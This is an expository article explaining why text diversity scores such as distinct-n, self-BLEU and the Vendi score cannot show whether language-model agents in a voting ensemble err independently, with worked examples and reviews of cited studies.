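# Why text diversity scores do not show whether language-model agents err independently

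## What it means for agents to err independently

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce writing, including answers to questions. Developers often put one question to several such programs, or to the same program several times, and combine the answers. Each answer comes from an agent, which is one configured run of a language model, consisting of the model, its instructions and its sampling settings. The trained model an agent uses is its base model, and several agents can share one. Agents on the same base model may differ in their sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. They may also differ in persona, an instruction that gives an agent a role or character, such as "sceptical verifier".

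An agent typically writes out some reasoning and then gives an answer. Its conclusion is the content of that answer, apart from the wording and the reasoning around it. The simplest way to combine several agents is a majority vote, in which the system adopts the conclusion that more than half of the agents reached. If a question has many possible answers and no conclusion wins a majority, systems usually adopt the most common one, the plurality.

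The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a jury judges better than a single juror. His theorem, as set out in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008), assumes that jurors choose between two alternatives by simple majority, that all have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that they vote independently. Under these assumptions, a jury of any odd size is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues) reports that three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time are right 78.4% of the time by majority vote, and nine are right 90.1% of the time.

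This all depends on the last assumption. A vote repairs one agent's mistake only if most of the other agents get that question right. If all of them fail on the same questions, the vote is only as accurate as one agent, however many there are. Kuncheva and colleagues worked through every case of a small example in which three classifiers (programs that sort items into classes) are each right on 6 items out of 10. There are 28 ways to arrange this, and the majority is right on anything from 4 items to 9. In the worst arrangement, all three are right on the same four items, and only one is right on each of the other six, so it is outvoted. In the best, exactly two are right on each of nine items and all three miss the tenth. Independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would reach 64.8% by majority vote, so independence is not the best case. Agents do better when they fail together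 less often than chance would predict.

### Two agents over 100 questions

Suppose two agents answer the same 100 questions, and somebody with the answer key marks every conclusion right or wrong.

| | Second agent right | Second agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First agent wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The co-failure rate is the share of questions that both agents get wrong, here 12%. In the literature on ensembles (combinations of predictive models), it is called "double-fault" and is one of several diversity measures built from the same four cells. If the agents erred independently, the co-failure rate would be the product of their error rates: 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044, or 4.4 joint failures in 100 questions. The table has nearly three times as many. The second agent is wrong on 22% of all questions but on 60% of those that the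 first agent misses, which are the ones where its help is needed.

The co-failure rate on its own can mislead, because it rises as agents get weaker. Two agents that are each wrong half the time share 25 failures in 100 even if they are perfectly independent. The correctness correlation allows for this. Write each agent's record as a column of ones (right) and zeros (wrong) and take the ordinary correlation between the columns. For columns of this kind it reduces to a quantity known as phi:

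φ = (70 × 12 − 10 × 8) / √(80 × 20 × 78 × 22) = 760 / 1,657 ≈ 0.46

Phi is 0 when joint failures occur as often as they would if the agents erred independently, and 1 when two agents fail on exactly the same questions. If their error rates differ, phi cannot reach 1. In this example, if every failure of the first agent were also a failure of the second, phi would reach its maximum of 0.94.

Agents' errors can be positively correlated even if the agents never communicate or copy anything. Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time on each of 80 easy questions and 15% of the time on each of 20 hard ones, and it is run twice. On any given question, the two runs are independent draws. Over the whole set, though, each run is right 79% of the time, and both are wrong on about 14.7 questions, compared with the 4.4 expected from multiplying their overall error rates. The correlation between their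 errors, phi, is about 0.62. If each question has only two options, a majority vote over more and more runs settles at 80 questions right, one more than a single run averages. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between independent samples of one model to the unequal difficulty of the questions, and finds that accuracy under plurality voting converges to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

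Repeated draws from one model have zero correlation by construction on a single fixed question, but this does not hold for their right-or-wrong records across a set of questions, which determine whether a vote is worth taking. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) states that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction, which is true only in the first sense. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on 174,384 votes, supports this distinction. It reports that committees of three made by resampling one model at a temperature of 0.7 reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by only 0.001.

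### The effective number of votes

With more than two agents it helps to turn the correlation into a count. Let n agents each be right with probability p, and let every pair have correctness correlation r. The share of agents that are right varies from question to question, and its variance, as given in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. For m independent agents it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

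m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five agents at r = 0.46 are equivalent to 5/2.84, or about 1.8, independent votes. Adding agents hardly helps, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. Fifty agents at the same correlation are equivalent to about 2.1 votes, and no number of agents would exceed 2.2.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples of people who resemble their neighbours. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven model families that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average phi between models over 1,000 items was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas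 independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of those 51 items may be debatable. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67.

The formula behind "1.8 votes" describes how widely the vote share varies around its average, not how accurate the majority is. The majority's accuracy depends on how often the share of correct votes exceeds one half, which pairwise correlations do not determine. Kaniovski computed the possible range for three voters who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Over 100 questions, all three might be right on 55, exactly two on 15 and exactly one on 30. The majority is then right on 70, fewer than the 75 a single voter gets. Or all three might be right on 45, exactly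 two on 45 and none on the remaining 10, so the majority is right on 90. Independent voters would get about 84. Individual accuracy, correlation, co-failure rate (10%) and the effective number of votes (about 2.1) are the same in both cases. The cases differ in how failures are distributed across all three voters at once, which a table of two agents cannot show. The correlation is a good warning sign, but measuring the accuracy of a vote requires holding it and checking the results against the correct answers.

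### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

The table records only right and wrong. On a question with more than two possible answers, two agents can both be wrong and still disagree, which can change the result of a vote. Suppose two of five agents are right. If the other three give three different wrong answers, the right answer wins the plurality with two votes to one for each of the others. If the three give the same wrong answer, that answer wins by three to two. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that its own voting model, which tracks only right and wrong, is the pessimistic case for open-ended answers.

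Varied mistakes can also make a team look more independent than it is. Bertalanič and Fortuna tracked the variety of answers and the redundancy of right-or-wrong records in teams of up to 30 agents on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On word problems with free-form numerical answers, when each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others', variety kept growing with team size, reaching the equivalent of about six distinct answers at 30 agents. But the effective number computed from the right-or-wrong records levelled off. Different wrong numbers add to the variety of answers even when the agents fail on the same questions.

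Wrong-answer agreement is how often two agents give the same wrong answer, and the figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. Suppose the two agents chose the same wrong answer on 9 of the 12 questions in the table that both missed. Agreement is then 75% of the questions that both missed, but only 30% of the 30 questions that at least one of them missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the second denominator. Comparisons between pairs of unequal accuracy also need a correction for chance agreement.

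### How far real models err together

The largest study uses the first of these denominators. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run from Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures, which makes picking the best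 model from each provider a less promising way to get independent errors.

These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong together, so they are not correctness correlations. Some of the agreement also has a less worrying cause, which is faulty test questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on a similar test and found that every pair agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, but in six of these the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional, and seven questions cannot explain a pattern found across thousands of shared errors. Still, a near-unanimous mistake is a reason to check the answer key before attributing the error to the models.

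More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, 305 legal questions with four options each. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (Chance would give a third if this figure counts pairs of models, and more if it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option.) A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on most of the questions the vote got wrong, some model had the right answer.

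Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to correlated errors, which explain most of it but perhaps not all. The 15 models range in accuracy from 0.577 to 0.905, and giving the weakest the same weight as the strongest lowers the vote's accuracy even where errors are independent. The vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model, which scored about 0.75. But 15 independent voters at that average would be right about 98% of the time, and equal weighting cannot explain a shortfall of that size. No combination of models could have avoided some of the joint failures, because a few of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or a ruling too recent for the models' training data.

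All of these measurements needed an answer key. Developers who put agents to work seldom have one, since they don't need agents for questions whose answers they already know, and marking a fresh sample by hand takes time and expertise. They always have the outputs, so they score those instead. A text diversity score is any number computed from the text of the outputs alone, without knowing which answers are right. It might count the different word sequences the agents used, or measure how far apart their answers lie once another model has turned each into a list of numbers. Such a score is easy to compute, and a high one is easily taken as evidence that the agents will not fail together. Whether it is depends on what developers can infer from the score about the four cells of the table, especially the 12 questions that both agents got wrong.

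## Distinct-n and self-BLEU: counting shared words

The simplest text diversity scores count how often a set of outputs repeats words and short phrases. Distinct-n and self-BLEU use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "The ball costs" contains three 1-grams and two 2-grams, "the ball" and "ball costs".

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. It is 1 if no n-gram repeats, and it falls towards 0 as the outputs become more repetitive. Psychologists used the one-word version on children's speech as early as the 1940s. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) applied it to chatbots, which at the time often answered "I don't know". Four stock phrases made up 32% of the replies that the paper's standard model gave to lines of film dialogue.

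Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* in 2002, compares a candidate translation with one or more human translations, called references. For each n up to a limit N, usually 4, it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in any single reference, so a candidate that repeats "the" seven times gets 2/7 against a sentence containing it twice. With p₁ to p_N for these shares:

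BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP is a brevity penalty based on the candidate's length, c, and the closest reference length, r. It equals e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r, and 1 otherwise.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned BLEU into a diversity score, self-BLEU, by scoring each output with all the others as references, then averaging the scores. Identical outputs score 1, and a higher score means less diversity. The researchers wanted to detect mode collapse, in which a text generator produces one sentence, or a few similar ones, over and over. Among six generators trained on image captions, self-BLEU-5 (N = 5) ranged from 0.41 to 0.78.

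In chatbots and caption generators, repetition was itself the fault, so researchers could measure it without checking whether the outputs were correct. They also computed distinct-n over replies to thousands of different messages, whereas a developer checking a team of agents compares several answers to one question. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) calls the first across-input diversity and the second per-input diversity. The scores can be computed in either case, but answers to one question may share most of their words simply because they are about the same subject.

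### One conclusion in three wordings, three conclusions in one

A well-known puzzle shows what affects the scores. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting wrong answer is 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Suppose two teams of three agents reply as follows.

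| Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|
| the ball costs ten cents | the ball costs 5 cents |
| a dime is what it sells for | the ball costs 10 cents |
| subtracting one dollar leaves $0.10 | the ball costs 15 cents |

All the agents in set P reach the same wrong conclusion. Those in set Q reach three different conclusions, one of them right.

If we count anything between spaces as a word, set P has 5 + 7 + 5 = 17 words, all different, so distinct-1 is 17/17 = 1.0. The three outputs contain 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 two-word sequences, also all different, so distinct-2 is 14/14 = 1.0.

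Set Q has 15 words, of which only seven are different: "the", "ball", "costs", "cents" and the three numbers. Distinct-1 is 7/15, or 0.47. Of its 12 two-word sequences, eight are different: "the ball", "ball costs", and one on each side of each number. Distinct-2 is 8/12, or 0.67. (Li and colleagues divided by the number of words even when they counted 2-grams. Their version gives 14/17 = 0.82 for P and 8/15 = 0.53 for Q.)

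To calculate self-BLEU-2 for set Q, we can start with "the ball costs 5 cents" as the candidate and the other two outputs as references. Four of its five words occur in a reference, so p₁ = 4/5. Two of its four 2-grams, "the ball" and "ball costs", also occur in a reference, so p₂ = 2/4. All the outputs have the same length, so there is no penalty, and BLEU is √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63. The other two outputs have the same BLEU score, so their average, self-BLEU-2, is also about 0.63. In set P, no two outputs share a word, so p₁, p₂ and self-BLEU-2 are all 0.

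| | Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Different conclusions | 1 | 3 |
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Self-BLEU-2 (lower means more diverse) | 0 | 0.63 |

P is the more diverse set on every score. Using the usual limit of four words doesn't put the sets in the right order either. Every 4-gram in Q contains the number, so none occurs in another output. p₄ is therefore 0, which makes the whole product 0. Unless the software smooths zero counts, self-BLEU-4 is 0 for both sets.

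These sets are invented and extreme, so they cannot show how often real agents behave like this, but they do show that agents can get a perfect diversity score while all giving the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues had seen a mild form of this problem. When they combined their method with an existing technique for diversifying outputs, lexical diversity rose but semantic diversity did not. They gave the example of "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". Identical outputs always have identical conclusions, so a self-BLEU of 1 from a pair of agents is a good reason to suspect that one of them is redundant on that question, but a self-BLEU of 0 does not show that either adds anything.

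### How little the conclusion weighs in a long output

In set Q the number is one word in five, but agents usually write much more before they answer. Suppose three agents each write the same 199 words of reasoning, containing 120 different words, and then a number that appears nowhere else in the text. If all three give the same number, the set has 121 different words out of 600, and distinct-1 is 0.2017. If they give three different numbers, it has 123, and distinct-1 is 0.2050. Going from one conclusion to three raises the score by 2/600, or 0.0033.

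A change of style can also raise distinct-1 by 2/600. This happens if one agent replaces two words of its reasoning with two that no agent had used, and the original words still appear in the other outputs.

Self-BLEU changes just as little. With the same number at the end of all three outputs, it is 1. With three different numbers, each output has exactly one unmatched n-gram of each length, the one that contains its final word. The shares of matched n-grams, for lengths one to four, are 199/200, 198/199, 197/198 and 196/197. Their product is 196/200, and the fourth root of that is 0.995. Replacing a word in the middle of the text with a synonym has a larger effect than changing the final number, because the word is in two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. If one agent changes such a word and keeps the common answer, the BLEU score of its output falls to 0.987.

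### Length, tokenisation and team size

Length is the best-known influence on the scores that is unrelated to what the agents think or how they phrase it. Each additional word adds one to the denominator of distinct-1 but adds to the numerator only if it is new. Ordinary prose keeps reusing words such as "the" and "is", so longer texts tend to score lower. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports scores for 500 news articles, which averaged 452 words, and their human-written summaries, which averaged 52. On the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4, which has a maximum of 4, the articles scored 2.64 and the summaries 3.16. This difference is not good evidence that the summaries use a richer vocabulary. Similarly, a team of terse agents can outscore a team of wordy ones without being any more varied.

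Self-BLEU depends less on text length, with which it correlated only weakly in that study, but more on the software used to compute it. BLEU scores vary with tokenisation, the rules for splitting text into the units counted as words. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found that common configurations gave scores up to 1.8 points apart on a 100-point scale, mainly because of differences in tokenisation and the related clean-up of reference texts. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports BLEU-4 scores of 22.92 and 20.37 for the same system's published outputs under two implementations.

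Tokenisation can even hide a difference between answers. Language models cut text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and researchers sometimes use these tokens for scoring. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) computes self-BLEU over several responses to one prompt with the Qwen2.5-7B tokeniser, because text sampled at high temperature does not always have spaces between its units. If a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, set Q has 17 tokens, since "10" and "15" count as two each. The seven distinct tokens are the four template words and the digits 5, 1 and 0. The answer "15" adds no new token, because its digits already occur in "5" and "10". Distinct-1 is 7/17, or 0.41, and it would be the same if the third agent had answered "10" like the second.

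Both scores also depend on the number of outputs. If set Q is extended to n agents, each with a different one-word number in the same sentence, there are 4 + n different words out of 5n. Distinct-1 is then 0.47 for three agents, 0.28 for ten and 0.21 for a hundred. It approaches 0.2 even though no two agents agree. Self-BLEU generally rises with more outputs, indicating less diversity, because each candidate has more references to match. Papineni and colleagues saw the same effect in translation, where one human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compares each sampled text with 4,999 others, while an agent in a team of five has only four references, so a threshold for "diverse" taken from one setting is not valid in the other.

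A programming error can also determine the self-BLEU score. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that the official self-BLEU code kept its references from the first evaluation, so it compared later outputs with old ones. After a fix that drew candidates and references from the same set, every model scored 1, presumably because each sentence was now among its own references.

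### What the corrections correct

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a distinct score adjusted for length. They keep the number of different words, N, but replace the denominator. Instead of the total number of words, C, they use the number of different words to be expected if all C were random draws from a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

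N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The suggested value for V is 30,522, the vocabulary size of an older language model called BERT. In a collection of 30,000 words, the denominator drops to about 19,100, a substantial allowance for length. For the three long rationales it drops only from 600 to 594, so the change from one conclusion to three raises the score by 0.0034 instead of 0.0033. Sets P and Q still score 1.00 and 0.47 after rounding. The correction suits collections of thousands of replies, but when a small team answers one question, it barely changes the score and removes little of its dependence on length.

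Liu and colleagues tested the adjusted score against human ratings of ten dialogue systems. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for the original. They asked the raters to judge lexical diversity, which they explained using meaningless strings of letters. The result therefore supports the score as a measure of varied vocabulary, but doesn't show whether it measures differences in the conclusions that texts reach.

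Another remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. Guo and colleagues draw 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's outputs before counting. This controls for length, but five agents writing 200 words each produce only 1,000 words per question, so a 40,000-n-gram sample has to mix many questions together. Another established method averages over short windows of fixed length, but if the window is shorter than one agent's output, it mostly measures how much each agent repeats itself and misses most of the repetition between agents.

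*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tries truncating all texts to the length of the shortest. On one of the scores, this changed which model looked most repetitive, from StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, to Llama-2. The paper calls truncation a crude control and notes that it discards the end of longer texts. An agent's conclusion usually comes at the end of its output. Cutting the three 200-word rationales to 199 words would remove their different answers and leave three identical texts.

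*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting the compression ratio, which is the size of the combined text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Compression programs save space by storing repeated strings only once, so a high ratio means much repetition. The ratio is quick to compute and correlates well with most of the slower scores because, according to the paper, they "all revolve around n-gram repetition". Like those scores, it therefore cannot distinguish a new conclusion from a new phrase.

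All these remedies change the denominator, the sample or the method of finding repeats. They still treat two strings as the same only when the characters match, which is why Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, describe n-gram scores as sensitive by design to the form of language and not its meaning. Guo and colleagues found an extreme case when they followed one model, OLMo, through training. Its lexical diversity was exceptionally high at the start, when the untrained model produced random tokens.

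A developer could instead reduce each output to its conclusion and write all the conclusions in the same notation. Set P's three outputs then contain one distinct answer and set Q's contain three, which ranks the sets correctly. But a person or program must first recognise that "ten cents", "a dime" and "$0.10" are the same amount, which can't be done by counting shared words.

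## Embedding spread and the Vendi score: counting directions

Many developers compare texts by meaning using an encoder, a second model that turns each output into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar texts are meant to have embeddings that are close together. A score then summarises how widely the embeddings spread.

### From a text to a direction

An encoder splits a text into tokens and starts with a list of numbers for each one. A neural network adjusts each list based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". The encoder then merges the lists into one, often by averaging them. The merged list has the same length whether the text is a sentence or a page, which for the encoder nomic-embed-text is 768 numbers.

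The list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. Most scores compare only the directions of two arrows, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Mean pairwise cosine distance is one minus the cosine, averaged over all pairs of outputs. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most commonly used of the 21 embedding-based diversity measures it compares. Averaging hides the pattern of similarities. Suppose four agents produce two different texts, each twice, and the embeddings of the two texts are at right angles. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of 0, so the mean distance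 is 4/6, or 0.67. Four different texts in which every pair has a cosine of 1/3 also have a mean distance of 0.67, although no agent has duplicated another.

### The Vendi score, step by step

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) proposed a measure that separates these two cases. The idea comes from ecology, where the effective number of species in a habitat is lower than the actual number when a few species dominate. The calculation has four steps.

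1. Choose a similarity function, or kernel, that gives 1 for identical texts. Write the similarity of every pair of the n outputs into an n × n table, K. Its diagonal consists of ones, since each output is identical to itself.
2. Divide K by n and find the eigenvalues of the result, λ₁ to λₙ. Each measures how much of the set lies along one of n directions, all at right angles to each other. For any valid kernel, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like shares.
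3. Take the Shannon entropy of the shares, H = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ), counting 0 log 0 as 0. It is 0 when one direction has everything and log n when all n directions have equal shares.
4. The Vendi score is e^H.

The last step turns the entropy into a count, which is 1 if all the outputs are identical and n if every pair has a similarity of 0. With the cosine as the kernel, the four agents that produced two texts score 2, and the four with cosines of 1/3 score 3.46.

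Now take three outputs in which every pair has a cosine of 0.888, the average in a study of real agents described below. Each row of K adds up to 1 + 0.888 + 0.888 = 2.776. The direction common to the three outputs accounts for 2.776/3 = 0.925 of the total, and the two directions in which they differ account for (1 − 0.888)/3 = 0.037 each. The common direction contributes 0.072 to the entropy and the other two together contribute 0.245, for a total of 0.317. The Vendi score is therefore e^0.317, or about 1.37 out of a possible 3.

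In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached the same formula from a different starting point. They define an effective channel as one independent source of information about the right answer, and K as the number of such channels in a team's outputs. (This K is a number, not Friedman and Dieng's table.) They assume, among other simplifications, that each new channel has a fixed chance, α, of uncovering any given piece of missing evidence. They then prove that the uncertainty expected to remain after K channels is at most (1 − α)^K of the original.

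Calculating K requires knowing the right answer, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from embeddings with the "effective channel count" K\*. They build a matrix of the cosines between all pairs of outputs, divide it by the sum of its diagonal, take the entropy of the eigenvalues in bits and raise 2 to that power. The diagonal holds n ones, so they are dividing by n, and raising 2 to an entropy in bits gives the same result as raising e to that entropy in nats. K\* is therefore the Vendi score with a cosine kernel.

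The theorem about K does not carry over to K\*. Yang and colleagues prove only that K\* lies between 1 and n, changes smoothly with the embeddings and does not depend on the order of the outputs. None of these properties involves the right answer. Yang and colleagues also say that K\* measures semantic diversity, not diversity of task-relevant information, so its relation to accuracy has to be settled by experiment.

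### One geometry, many counts

The "effective number" depends on the formula as well as on the agents. Patel (whose study comes next) also takes the exponential of an entropy, but starts from the singular values of the embedding matrix, which has one row per output. If the rows have length 1, these are the square roots of K's eigenvalues. For the three outputs above, the singular values are √2.776 = 1.67 and, twice, √0.112 = 0.33. As shares of their sum they are 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, so the entropy is 0.80 and the count is 2.2 instead of 1.37. The count is higher because taking square roots shrinks the large eigenvalue relative to the small ones, which gives the minor directions more weight.

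Both versions can be called "effective rank". Friedman and Dieng point out that the term comes from signal processing, where it means the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalised singular values. The Vendi score is the effective rank of K, while Patel's figure is the effective rank of the embedding matrix. Readers who miss this difference will misread published results. For example, Yang and colleagues report K\* between 1.20 and 1.52 for various teams on ARC, a set of school science questions, while Patel reports 2.17 for three agents on a single base model. Most of that gap could come from the formula rather than from greater diversity.

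The Vendi score also has a family of variants. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, introduced an order, q, that sets how much small eigenvalues matter:

VS_q = (λ₁^q + … + λₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0, the formula gives the number of non-zero eigenvalues. As q approaches 1, it approaches the ordinary Vendi score, and as q grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The table shows the results for the same three outputs.

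| Formula | Effective number (cosines all 0.888) |
|---|---|
| Vendi, q = 0 | 3.00 |
| Vendi, q = 0.1 | 2.68 |
| Singular values of the embedding matrix | 2.22 |
| Vendi, q = 0.5 | 1.82 |
| Vendi, q = 1 (the usual score, K\*) | 1.37 |
| Vendi, q = 2 | 1.16 |
| Vendi, q = ∞ | 1.08 |

Pasarkar and Dieng had good reasons for offering a choice of order. In their examples with coloured shapes, the ordinary score stayed at about 3 when a rare fourth kind appeared, whereas scores of order below 1 reflected the addition. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, and the infinite order for detecting duplicates. A developer who follows the first recommendation would count between 1.8 and 2.7 effective agents in this team, and one who follows the second would count hardly more than one.

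When all pairs have the same cosine c, the score of infinite order in the last row of the table is n / (1 + (n − 1)c). This is the formula for the effective number of votes, with c in place of the correctness correlation r. The two results are interchangeable only if c equals r, which nothing in the geometry of the texts guarantees.

The Vendi score also depends on the kernel. A common alternative to the cosine is the Gaussian kernel, e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings and σ, the bandwidth, sets how fast similarity falls with distance. For vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.888, d² is 0.224. At a bandwidth of 1, the ordinary Vendi score of the three outputs is 1.36, close to the score with the cosine kernel. At a bandwidth of 0.2, it is 2.99, so the same texts count as almost completely different.

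The Vendi score also depends on the number of outputs. If every pair keeps a cosine of 0.888, the mean distance stays at 0.112 however many agents there are, but the Vendi score rises from 1.37 with three agents to 1.73 with ten and 2.36 with a hundred. It rises because each new output adds a small direction of its own. In contrast, the effective number of votes at a fixed correlation soon stops growing. K\* can therefore rise as a team gets larger even if every new agent is just as similar to the others as the old ones were.

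Even in much larger samples, the Vendi score may still change as more items are added. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, tested this on photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings. With a cosine kernel the score had almost stopped changing at 5,000 images, but with a Gaussian kernel it was still rising markedly at 20,000. A team of five agents produces far fewer outputs, so its Vendi score on one question describes those five outputs and can't be read as an estimate of how varied the agents' answers would be over many runs.

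### Three personas on one model

Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, used these tools to check whether personas make agents complementary. Three agents on the open model Qwen2.5-14B received the personas "methodical solver", "skeptical verifier" and "concise expert". They answered the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, at a temperature of 0.7. Each wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning, which nomic-embed-text turned into a vector. The mean cosine was 0.888 and the effective rank, from singular values, was 2.17. (Three outputs with every cosine at exactly 0.888 would give 2.22, but Patel's figures are averages over questions.)

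On 100 harder problems from the competition mathematics set MATH-500, the cosine rose to between 0.904 and 0.907 and the effective rank fell to 2.09. Patel calls the pattern "representational collapse" and concludes that such a team has the effective diversity of about two independent chains of reasoning. The team's ordinary Vendi score would be less than 1.5. A second run on GSM8K again gave cosines between 0.877 and 0.888.

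The study also uses the embeddings to weight the agents' votes. After the first round of reasoning, each agent sees up to 300 characters of what the others wrote and answers again. Each vote is then weighted in proportion to one minus the agent's mean cosine with the others, so the agent least similar to the others gets the most weight. One version uses the embeddings as they are. A second mildly evens out their directions, which changed the cosines by less than 0.01. A third makes them orthogonal (at right angles) by subtracting from each vector the part that lies along the earlier ones and then restoring its length. This sets every cosine to 0 and the effective rank to 3.

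| Percentage correct on 100 GSM8K questions | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 82 | 79 |
| Majority of five samples from one agent | 84 | 85 |
| Three personas, embeddings as they are | 87 | 85 |
| Three personas, directions mildly evened out | 86 | 83 |
| Three personas, orthogonal embeddings | 83 | 84 |

In the first run, the geometrically perfect team scored 83%, four points less than the team with unmodified embeddings. But the scores of individual methods changed by one to three points between runs, and the order of the top methods changed too. Patel says the differences are within this variation, so the results don't support a ranking of the methods.

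Another reason not to read much into the gap, which the study does not mention, is that with three agents these weights can never overturn a two-to-one majority. Each agent's weight is proportional to its average distance from the other two. If the first agent dissents, its weight is (d₁₂ + d₁₃)/2, where d₁₂, d₁₃ and d₂₃ are the distances between the agents. The other two have a combined weight of (d₁₂ + d₁₃)/2 + d₂₃, which is never smaller. The embeddings can therefore decide the vote only when all three agents give different answers, or when the two agreeing agents have identical embeddings, which makes a tie. With orthogonal embeddings all the weights are equal, so that version is an ordinary vote. It has no differences in weight to distort, although Patel attributes its lower score to distorted weights that no longer track differences in reasoning.

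The same argument applies to the test of a second encoder. Patel repeated the experiment on 50 questions with mxbai-embed-large, which produces vectors of 1,024 numbers. The mean cosine was 0.908 and the effective rank 2.09, so changing the encoder shifted the measurement about as much as moving from school problems to competition problems. Accuracy with weighted voting was 80%, no better than a single agent and six points below the majority of five samples. Patel attributes the loss to the encoder, but in this protocol the encoder affects only how the vote resolves three-way splits, not what the agents write. The six-point difference also amounts to just three questions.

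The similarity measurement also calls for caution. The encoder received at most 128 tokens of each agent's reasoning, while a single agent used 319 tokens per question on average, so some of the embedded texts may well have stopped before reaching an answer. The votes also came from a later round than the embedded drafts. Patel did not report how often the agents failed on the same questions. The cosine of 0.888 between drafts is consistent with shared errors, but it does not measure how many errors the agents share.

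### What encoders learn to capture

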